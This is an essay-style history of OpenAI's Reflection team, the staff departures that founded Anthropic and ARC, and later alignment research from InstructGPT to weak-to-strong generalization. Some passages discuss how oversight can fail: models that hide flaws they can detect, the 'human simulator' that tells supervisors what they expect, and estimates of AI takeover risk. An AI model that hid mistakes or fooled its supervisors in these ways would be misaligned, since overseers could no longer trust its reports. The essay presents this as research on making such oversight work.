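The table covers those co-founders who had been on OpenAI's staff, the Reflection team, and two other OpenAI researchers who ended up at ARC.

| Person | Role at OpenAI around 2020 | First destination | Later moves |
|---|---|---|---|
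| Paul Christiano | Head of the Reflection team | Founded ARC | US AI Safety Institute; back at ARC by mid-2026; OpenAI Foundation board from September 2026 |
| Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu, Ziegler, Lowe and Voss | Reflection team | Four of the six still at OpenAI in August 2022 | None at Anthropic as of August 2022 |
| Beth Barnes | Research on debate | ARC | Led ARC's model-testing group, now the separate organisation METR |
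| Jacob Hilton | Research on human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability | ARC | Executive director of ARC by December 2025; still a researcher there in September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Anthropic | Still there in June 2026, as chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Anthropic | Still there in June 2026 |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability | Anthropic | Still there in June 2026 |
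| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Anthropic | Still there in June 2026 |
| Sam McCandlish | Research on scaling laws | Anthropic | Still there in June 2026 |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Anthropic | Still there in June 2026 |

The people who went to Anthropic had built large models, measured them, looked inside them or worked on policy. Most of that work could fairly be called experimental, but they weren't the experimental half of Christiano's team. The people who went to ARC weren't simply OpenAI's theorists, either. Barnes had spent 2019 observing human debates, and at ARC she led a group that tested models. Hilton had worked on human feedback, among other things. Christiano is the only person in the table who clearly switched between experimental and theoretical research.

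The usual account better describes the people who came up with the ideas and wrote the early papers, who did scatter. By the spring of 2021, the three people who wrote the debate paper were at three different organisations. Most of the people who had been carrying out the work at the end of 2020 stayed.

OpenAI's safety staff shrank only briefly. Hilton roughly estimated that in August 2022 the company had 30 researchers working on alignment, 15 on policy and 100 on capabilities.

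### Christiano's reasons

Three days after announcing ARC, Christiano took questions from the public online. One of the first was why so many people had left OpenAI around the same time he did. He answered only for himself, saying that he mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment. He had always expected to return to it at some point, and he didn't think OpenAI was the best place for it. He would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure hadn't given him a team to manage.

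He said the timing was "definitely not a complete coincidence", though some important coincidences played a part. Many of the people he used to talk to at OpenAI had left, so he had less to gain by staying and more from talking to people outside. The departures had also led OpenAI to reshuffle its safety work, and it felt like an unusually good time to change who ran his team. He added that this last reason might be a rationalization.

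He still believed in the team's work. He had stayed at OpenAI as long as he did largely because he wanted to see strong teams apply the best available methods to the best available models and learn what that takes in practice. He gave two arguments for such teams. If alignment turned out not to be extremely hard, people could still fail by doing a poor job when it mattered, and experienced teams would help prevent that. If it needed big new ideas, somebody would have to test them and put them to use. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do this kind of work.

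He was also more hopeful about theory than most people he knew, which probably helps explain why he wanted to work on it full time. He thought there was about a 50% chance of finding an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that looks on paper as though it should just work. He said people around him tended to think this wouldn't happen but were glad he was trying.

When TIME asked him the same question two years later, he again gave his return to theory as the first reason and his collaborators' departure as the second. He said that his comparative advantage was in theory, and that he had taken up experiments largely because so few people were doing them and he could help get them started. He also said he had thought "a little bit" about influence on policy. He expected that AI companies would need outside pressure to adopt responsible policies, and that it would help to have people who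 didn't look like partisans of one lab. The two accounts match well and neither is especially flattering to him, so there is little reason to doubt them.

### What Anthropic's founders have said

Amodei's explanations have become blunter over the years.

His first public words on the subject were friendly. He told colleagues at a staff meeting in December 2020 that he was proud of what they had done together, that he and OpenAI shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence, and that everyone in the field had to work together to make things go well. OpenAI published these remarks in its own announcement, which was unlikely to include any complaints he had.

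In a March 2022 interview quoted in *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak's notes on the company, Dario Amodei said that he and his colleagues had been making a "focused bet" on scaling plus safety inside a larger organisation. They eventually decided that it would be better to have an organisation devoted entirely to that bet, which could make all its strategic decisions with the bet in mind. Daniela Amodei gave much the same reason, saying they had wanted to bring that group of people together to build AI systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on.

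Dario Amodei explained why he left in a July interview, published as Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Amodei said that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. The first was that models would keep getting better, almost without end, as developers put more computing power into them. The second was that scaling wouldn't be enough, because more computing power doesn't give a model the right values. The group trusted one another and wanted to work together, so they left to start a company.

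This is compatible with Amodei's view in 2018 or 2019, as Irving remembers it, that good behaviour would persist as models were scaled up once developers had trained it in.

Later he began to talk about the people he had left behind. The Decoder reported him as saying that he left because he no longer believed the leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements. He went further in the June 2026 Bloomberg interview, saying that there were many valid disagreements to have about safety and that he had had some with OpenAI, but that these alone weren't enough reason to leave. He said it was very hard to stay because he felt that people weren't honest and that their values weren't what they claimed. "Why argue with someone", he asked, if you don't trust them and don't share their vision? Business Today (2026) used that line as its headline.

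The older and newer versions fit together, though they can be read as a change of story. A group whose members trust one another and want to make all the strategic decisions themselves may well distrust whoever is making those decisions now. He became willing to say more over time. He had reasons to be too polite in 2020, when he was leaving on good terms, at least officially, and had a company to start, and reasons to be too harsh by 2026, when he ran OpenAI's closest rival. The parts that stayed the same, his bet on scaling with safety and his wish to run it with people he trusted, are therefore probably the safest to rely on.

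Amodei's complaints, both early and late, were about OpenAI's leaders and direction, not Christiano's team or the merits of theory. If the departures had been a split between experimenters and theorists, both sides would probably have mentioned it, but only Christiano did.

### What OpenAI said

OpenAI said little about why Amodei and his colleagues left. It reported that they expected their project to "focus less on product development and more on research", and said it supported the move. Altman thanked Amodei and said he looked forward to working with the new group for years to come.

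In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was reorganizing to bring research, product and safety closer together, with Murati in charge of research, products and partnerships. Earlier that year the company had released GPT-3 and its first commercial product, a service that let customers use the model. Murati said OpenAI would use models carefully in products, gaining experience in deploying them safely, and would continue to publish research that didn't depend on immediate product goals. Altman called safety a company-wide priority and a key part of her job.

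Hilton's 2022 post gave a sympathetic insider's explanation of this approach. He thought OpenAI released products both to raise money and to learn about safety, and that the alignment community's objections to the company's strategy were mostly disagreements about facts. OpenAI's leaders expected AI to advance more gradually than those critics did, were more optimistic that experiments on capable models would solve alignment, and were more afraid that somebody malicious would build AGI first. Hilton was describing the views of the wider community, not those of Anthropic's founders in particular. This is one of the parts of the post where Altman and Murati's review matters.

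### What the newspapers reported

Waters and Kruppa (2021) gave a more commercial explanation in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, published in the *Financial Times* on the day Anthropic announced its funding. Citing two people familiar with what had happened, they traced the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after it took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. The investment can't have been the immediate trigger, since about a year or more passed before anyone left. But OpenAI's own remark about products and research supports their explanation.

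The most detailed account appeared five years later, in a *Wall Street Journal* article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Hagey and Jin (2026) interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and people close to the companies' leaders. The reporters agreed that Anthropic's founders left over concerns about safety, but added that the quarrel was also about power and credit. Much of it involved Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder.

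Their account begins well before Microsoft's investment. In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main backer, asked Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to list what every employee had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed 10% to 20% of its 60 employees, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. That autumn a policy adviser Amodei had hired gave a presentation on how OpenAI might help companies and governments coordinate on advanced AI. Brockman saw it as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting.

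Musk left in early 2018. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge, and Altman did. Amodei soon found out that Altman had also told the two men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job.

A fight followed over whether Brockman could work on the language model project, which Daniela Amodei was leading with Radford. She offered to step down rather than have him on it. At a staff meeting, Dario listed the reasons against Brockman, including that Radford didn't want to work with him, and Radford was mortified. Altman and Brockman gave in.

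Amodei became vice president of research at the end of 2019, but conflict resumed a few months later. Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it, and he said he had heard it from another executive. Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it. By March 2020 the senior staff were writing reviews of one another, and Brockman accused Daniela in his review of abusing her power.

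Late in the year, as a group formed around Amodei to start a new company, Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. In his last weeks he wrote a long memo about two types of AI company. A "market" company, like OpenAI, tries to improve the world by building and selling useful products. A "public-good" company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

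If these scenes are accurate, they explain why Amodei now talks about honesty more than about safety policy. Some of the evidence seems solid. For instance, Hagey and Jin quote a November 2019 email in which Altman told the board that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". Other scenes depend on memories of private rows six or more years earlier, from people who worked for or were close to two companies preparing to go public. Still, the article doesn't read like one side's version. Amodei comes across as touchy about credit, for example when he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to see Barack Obama without having told him.

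The memo also clarifies the Microsoft explanation. Amodei objected to the balance between business and the company's other work, not to selling things, since a quarter of his ideal company was a business. Anthropic has since had trouble with that balance too, as Amodei acknowledged in an interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*. That article says he left OpenAI "partly" because he thought it wasn't focusing enough on safety. The word "partly" is accurate and worth keeping, since news stories often reduce the whole split to a phrase like this.

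### Christiano since 2021

ARC began on a much smaller scale than Anthropic. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, by July 2022 it had received a little over $260,000 from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, well under 1% of the sum Anthropic announced at its launch. ARC also set up a group to test AI models, ARC Evals, which later became the independent organisation METR. Barnes led the group when it separated from ARC, according to Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*. Christiano advised METR and sat on its board for a time, but METR's *Paul Christiano* lists him as no longer affiliated.

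In 2024 he went into government, as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, the job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. When the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, he stayed on as technical lead and then as an adviser. By December 2025 Hilton was running ARC, as MATS's *Jacob Hilton* shows. (MATS is a training programme for alignment researchers.)

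MATS wrote in the June 2026 version of its profile *Paul Christiano* that he "previously ran" the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but the August version on its site gives his position as executive director. He most likely changed jobs in between. Christiano described himself as executive director on his own website in July, and in September ARC listed him as executive director, president and one of three board members. Buck Shlegeris, his co-author on the amplification paper, is also on the board. Hilton remained as a researcher.

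Christiano returned to OpenAI on 9 September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards as a director, but the Foundation's own description is more reliable. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* adds that the committee has the final say over releases of new models.

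He kept his advisory job in government, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. The Foundation said that in that job he would stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were hiring officials to influence regulation.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was joining because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it rose to the occasion. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and didn't think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by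 behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. In 2023 he had told TIME that it was useful to have people who weren't seen as partisans of a lab, a role he now had to fill while sitting on a lab's board.

He was gloomier ten weeks later. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview he gave as a private citizen, he said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also argued that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought would take months at least. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he admitted few people shared this view. But he thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

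## What did the people who stayed at OpenAI do with the research?

When Christiano left in January 2021, the Reflection team was in the middle of a project that tried amplification on a real task. Jan Leike took over the team and finished the project. Leike was new to OpenAI, but in 2017 he had written an early paper on learning from human preferences with Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown. A year later, at DeepMind, he and his colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling*, in which people train assistants that help them judge the next, harder task. This method was similar enough to amplification that the team could describe its project as an example of both.

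### Summarizing a book without reading it

The project became *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), published in September. Six of its seven authors (Jeff Wu, Long Ouyang, Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Ryan Lowe and Christiano) had been on the Reflection team, and the seventh was Leike. Chelsea Voss was the only member of the old team who was not an author. So the most direct continuation of amplification came from OpenAI, and from almost all of the team that had supposedly split up.

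Checking a summary of a novel means reading the novel, which takes much longer than reading a Reddit post. The researchers estimated that collecting data this way would cost more than fifty times as much per example, so they broke the task up. A simple program cuts the book into passages short enough for GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. The model summarizes each passage in a fifth to a tenth of its length. The program then joins the summaries of ten or so neighbouring passages, the model summarizes the result, and the process repeats until one summary is left. If each round cut the text to an eighth, a novel of 100,000 words would shrink to 12,500, then to about 1,600, then to about 200. The model also gets its own summaries of what came before each passage, which helps it keep track of the story.

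The training followed the RLHF recipe from the Reddit work, except that this time labelers wrote the summaries the model first learned to imitate. They then compared the model's own attempts. At the bottom level, the labeler reads a passage of the book. Higher up, the labeler reads only the model's summaries of the passages and judges how well the next summary condenses them, so a person can give feedback on the summary of a whole book without having read the book.

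This is amplification's central idea, and Wu and colleagues called their method "a specific instantiation of iterated amplification", but it left out some of the original scheme. In the 2018 experiments a model learned to split up questions, whereas here a fixed program did the splitting. The researchers also didn't train a model to summarize a book in one step, because that would have needed a model that could take in a whole novel. The finished system therefore still has to build each summary up from the passages.

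To test how well the model summarized books, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary of it, then rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. The labelers' summaries sometimes got these scores too, but were much better on average. Many of the model's summaries read like a list of events.

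The project also settled a question from the Reddit experiment, where feedback might have beaten imitation only because the summaries to imitate were poor. This time, the same trained labelers both wrote and compared summaries of single passages. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With twice as much data, the mixture was clearly better. Comparisons also took a third as long to collect as written summaries.

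Splitting the book caused some of the errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A clue in a detective story may look too trivial to mention until the last chapter, by which time the summaries have dropped it. A slow build-up of resentment may never be important enough on any one page to get into a summary. Mistakes also added up from level to level, as they had on the toy puzzles. Training on the whole tree of summaries worked no better than training on just its first small branch, and the researchers weren't sure why.

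These results are more encouraging about the training method than about its assumption that a task can be divided into parts. People could supervise a task too long for them to check, but some of what mattered was lost in dividing it up, even though there is an obvious way to divide a novel.

### InstructGPT

In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton distinguished "practical" alignment, which tries to make OpenAI's current models behave as well as possible, from "scalable" alignment, which looks for methods that would still work on models that humans can't supervise. The book project was scalable alignment, but the practical work, which Lowe came to lead, had much more effect on the world.

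GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, which isn't the same as doing what somebody asks. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with three more story assignments. To fix this, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the summarization method to whatever OpenAI's customers typed in. The resulting model, InstructGPT, wrote the story when given the same request.

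The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. This is quicker than judging pairs one at a time, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

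This made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translating from French and answering questions about a text. The researchers call such a loss an *alignment tax* and worried that developers would skip any safety method with a high alignment tax. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in removed most of the loss.

Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 was first shown examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks that required using only a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

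InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, but this didn't always make it safer. It produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more when asked to be toxic. It also tended to accept false premises. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues specified that the model followed the wishes of the contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time, of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and indirectly of OpenAI's customers. They acknowledged that improving existing systems didn't directly address the problems that only superhuman ones would pose, but argued that it was worth doing because it provided steady evidence about what works.

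The paper on turning the Reflection team's method into a product has authors from all three groups. A footnote gives Amanda Askell's new employer as Anthropic and Christiano's as ARC. OpenAI used the same basic method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

### Getting the model to find the flaws

The third project returned to tasks that people can't judge well. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh, Wu, Ouyang, Leike and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team trained a model to criticize answers, including its own. The method is something like half of a debate, since the model raises an objection but there is no reply.

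The answers were short summaries of one aspect of a text. In one example, the model's summary of a story about a hard-working king called Steve says it is set in a medieval kingdom. The criticism is that the setting is a video game, Minecraft. In the main experiment, labelers had to find as many flaws as they could in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight criticisms written by the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

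Labelers with a model's help found about 50% more flaws in summaries. Some of these might not have been real flaws, since people might accept any criticism that sounds plausible. So the researchers also had some labelers write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden error. Other labelers found the hidden error 27% of the time on their own and 45% with the model's help. The labelers who wrote these summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid, and the share that passed hardly changed (73% without help, 71% with it).

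Larger models wrote better criticisms of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. Scalable oversight depends on this, because it would be no use if models learned to hide mistakes faster than they learned to point them out. But Saunders and colleagues also looked for flaws that a model could detect but didn't explain. They had the model write two answers to the same question, then chose the better one using either the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed or its written criticisms, with a person deciding how serious those were. On the summaries, using the model's estimate led to better choices than using its criticisms, and this gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones.

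Part of the gap may arise because the model recognizes a careless labeler's writing style and marks the answer down without having located any error. The gap also went the other way on two of the four artificial tasks, addition and reading comprehension. Still, the researchers said their approach offered no way to deal with flaws that a model can't put into words, and that this might be a core difficulty of alignment. They cited ARC's first report, on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Christiano had left OpenAI to work on the same problem.

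They also acknowledged that the task was too easy to prove much, because a person could judge one of these summaries without help in about ten minutes.

### Did human feedback speed up the race?

Some people who worry about AI risk think research on RLHF did more harm than good. They argue that it made language models useful enough to sell, which brought money and competitors into the field and left less time to make powerful systems safe. RLHF may also hide problems, because training a model to avoid visibly bad behavior gives its developers less reason to look for underlying ones.

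Christiano replied in 2023 that he had worked on RLHF because the simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people evaluate what it does, and the more ambitious schemes, including debate and amplification, build on that. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in how such training might fail. He thought it was hard to get anyone to work on those failures until the basic version existed.

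As for the race, he thought RLHF mattered little to profits at the time, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. Companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it, and he thought holding it back would have led people to underestimate what the models could do, with a more sudden shock later. His "wild" guess was that his own work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, bringing powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He didn't think RLHF hid problems that developers would otherwise have fixed properly. Without it, he thought, they would have found cruder ways to cover them up.

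One critic answered that ChatGPT was more or less GPT-3 with RLHF added, and that it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano attributed its success more to the free, convenient chat window and to the public not having noticed how good the models had become. The critic estimated that ChatGPT as a whole had added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of a 2023 total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept that estimate, and guessed that the launch had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, plus the harm of having more companies, and less careful ones, in the race.

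Christiano's claim about imitation looks like the weakest part of his case. Labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only on written demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF did more for users than making the model a hundred times larger, which is a strong commercial argument for it. But it is plausible that somebody else would soon have developed a method this useful, and if so, the research sped up its arrival by much less than critics feared.

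That argument also reduces the credit. Christiano said the objection he found most compelling was that the follow-up work to RLHF hadn't gone very well with GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for others to develop the method. He had expected debate and task-splitting to start giving interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he was off by a factor of about a hundred in model size.

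### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a much bigger effort, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of the existing alignment team had joined the new one. He had been following a three-part plan: human feedback, AI that helps people evaluate other AI, and eventually AI that does alignment research itself.

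Amplification, debate and critiques all aim to help the human supervise better. In the team's best-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead asked what happens if the supervisor remains less capable than the model. A capable model may already know how to judge whether a piece of code does what the user wanted. If so, a supervisor who makes mistakes might only have to show it which question to answer.

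Nobody has a superhuman model to try this on, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Their measure was the share of the gap between the two that the large model made up:

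performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 90% of the time when trained on correct answers. If the large model instead learns from the small model's labels and gets 75% right, it has recovered half the gap. If it only copies the small model's answers, it gets 60% right and has recovered none of the gap.

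The students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. When the researchers changed the training to also reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, it recovered nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, large students learned little from very weak supervisors, but they did better when the training went in steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one.

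The method did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and hardly ever more than 20%. RLHF relies on a reward model to make this prediction, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

The experiment bears on the old disagreement between Amodei and Irving about whether good behaviour carries over as models get stronger. It suggests that good behaviour carries over only partly, and least in the cases where developers most need it to. Even the good results may overstate how well the method works. The large models did better because they were rather bad at copying the mistakes of small ones, but a future model that has read a vast amount of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes. It could then learn to say what a person would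 say, a failure that ARC's report on ELK calls the *human simulator*. GPT-4 had also seen plenty of human-level work in its training data, whereas nobody can give a superhuman model examples of superhuman work.

When the student model was much stronger than its supervisor, it often improved early in training and then got worse as it began to copy the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later supported this with theory. It derived limits on the student's accuracy that depend on how good the supervisor is, and warned against training too long on the supervisor's labels.

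### How the team ended

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. He and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One of them said that nobody had ever specified how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year, or very little until the fourth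 year. Most said the trouble got worse after the fight over Altman, but one said it had been there from the beginning. They all spoke anonymously, and OpenAI didn't comment, but their accounts fit what Leike said under his own name.

OpenAI presented the change as a reorganization. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams and had begun weeks earlier. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and promised rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Later that month, according to Fortune (2024), OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee under Altman to advise on critical safety decisions.

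Leike joined Anthropic by the end of May 2024 to lead a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. There he again worked with Amodei and Brown, his co-authors from 2017. He had run Christiano's old team at OpenAI for three years and took its research programme to Anthropic, though Anthropic is usually described as having taken that programme in 2021.

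OpenAI still does alignment research in 2026, and its researchers publish informal results on a dedicated blog. Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, has used the blog to call for stronger safeguards and international coordination. OpenAI has not publicly announced a successor to Superalignment on the same scale. It dissolved a separate seven-person "mission alignment" team, which promoted the company's goal of making AGI benefit everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

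## What did the Anthropic founders take up, and what did they change?

Anthropic's founders kept the Reflection team's ideas of learning from human feedback and using AI to help supervise AI, but changed the setting. The Reflection team had worked on puzzles, physics questions and summaries, whereas Anthropic worked from the start on a general chat assistant and tried the simplest methods first. At its launch in May 2021, Anthropic said it would study how to make large models more reliable, build tools for interpreting them, and integrate human feedback more tightly into their development. Amodei expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

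### Why they wanted large models

Anthropic explained its reasoning most fully in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its main argument is that scientists make slow progress without close contact with what they study. There are too many possible AI systems, and too many ways for them to fail, for anyone to sort through "from the armchair alone". A theorist may worry about problems that never arise and miss a big one that does.

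That argument supports doing experiments, but a university could do experiments on small models. Anthropic gave further reasons for needing "frontier" models, the most capable that exist. Large models differ from small ones in ways that nobody can reliably predict, and the most serious dangers may appear only near human level. Some safety methods, including debate, work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, probably only evidence from large models will convince anyone.

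Anthropic didn't assume that the research would succeed, and it described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, RLHF and its offshoots are already nearly enough. In the intermediate one, alignment is possible but takes a big scientific effort. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and the company's job is to prove this and raise the alarm. Anthropic acknowledged that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Irving had made much the same point to Amodei at the blackboard.

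Training frontier models for the sake of safety may also speed up the race to build them. Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off, but argued that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on models far behind the frontier. It also pointed out that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, and that it had trained the first version of its assistant, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but held it back until the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak objected that the company's essay never discusses incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all be under great pressure to accelerate, and that it doesn't say how other labs would react. The criticism is fair. The delay was a sacrifice, but a company that wants to be at the frontier will find it hard to keep waiting for others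 to catch up, and by 2026 Anthropic was OpenAI's closest rival.

### Fourteen made-up conversations

The first of the assistant papers, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), came out in December 2021. It argued that if a problem can be addressed directly, "one needs a good excuse for not doing so". Alignment researchers had an excuse when there were no general-purpose AI systems to align, but they lost it once there were language models.

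The researchers called an AI aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant does what the user asks, concisely, and asks for any details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. It must also be honest about its own abilities, which takes more than imitating a modest expert. A harmless one isn't offensive and politely refuses to help build a bomb. These aims can conflict, and people disagree about what counts as harm, so Askell and colleagues said that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment. Irving's 2019 aim was for AI to do what people would want if they understood all the consequences. The later standard is easier to test, partly because it omits that condition.

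They began with a method that needs no training, which was to put a long prompt in front of the user's question. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations (about 4,600 words) in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A language model tends to continue a text in the same style, so it answers as that assistant would. Two of the researchers had written the prompt without much planning, and none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. Even so, the models often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently because such behaviour didn't fit the assistant's character.

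The team tried this on seven models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic text. With it, larger models produced less. The prompt made small models worse at writing code, probably because it confused them, but it made the two largest better.

A prompt this long takes up space and computing power every time anyone uses the model. The researchers therefore also trained a model to respond without the prompt as it would have responded with it, which they called *context distillation*. Training on the prompt itself would have a different effect. A model shown the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but training it on that list makes it treat such lists as common, without making it likely to start its next answer with 64.

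Contractors then chatted with pairs of models and chose the better replies, making about 6,000 comparisons. The models' ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues thought the two largest models did differ in quality, but that the contractors, who had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly, couldn't tell. This was a mild case of the problem that had worried the Reflection team, and it appeared in ordinary conversation with a model smaller than GPT-3.

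The second half of the paper examines when it is worth training a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, instead of just having a model imitate good examples. Anthropic trained its reward models with the formula from the Reddit project. Where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, they picked out the better answer much more reliably than models trained by imitation. This is probably because imitation must either learn from only the very best examples, of which there are few, or learn from mediocre ones too. Where an answer is simply right or wrong, as with code that must pass a set of tests, the two methods did about equally well.

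Human comparisons are expensive, so the researchers first trained the reward model on millions of free comparisons from public websites, such as more and less popular answers on Stack Exchange, or Wikipedia pages before and after an editor removed vandalism. Large models then needed far fewer human comparisons to learn a new task, even one with little resemblance to Stack Exchange. Askell and colleagues cited the amplification and debate papers to explain why this mattered. In both schemes, models train or evaluate other models, so the schemes may be only as reliable as the models doing the evaluating.

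### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Four months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) moved from prompting to full RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that gave two replies at every turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. They made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

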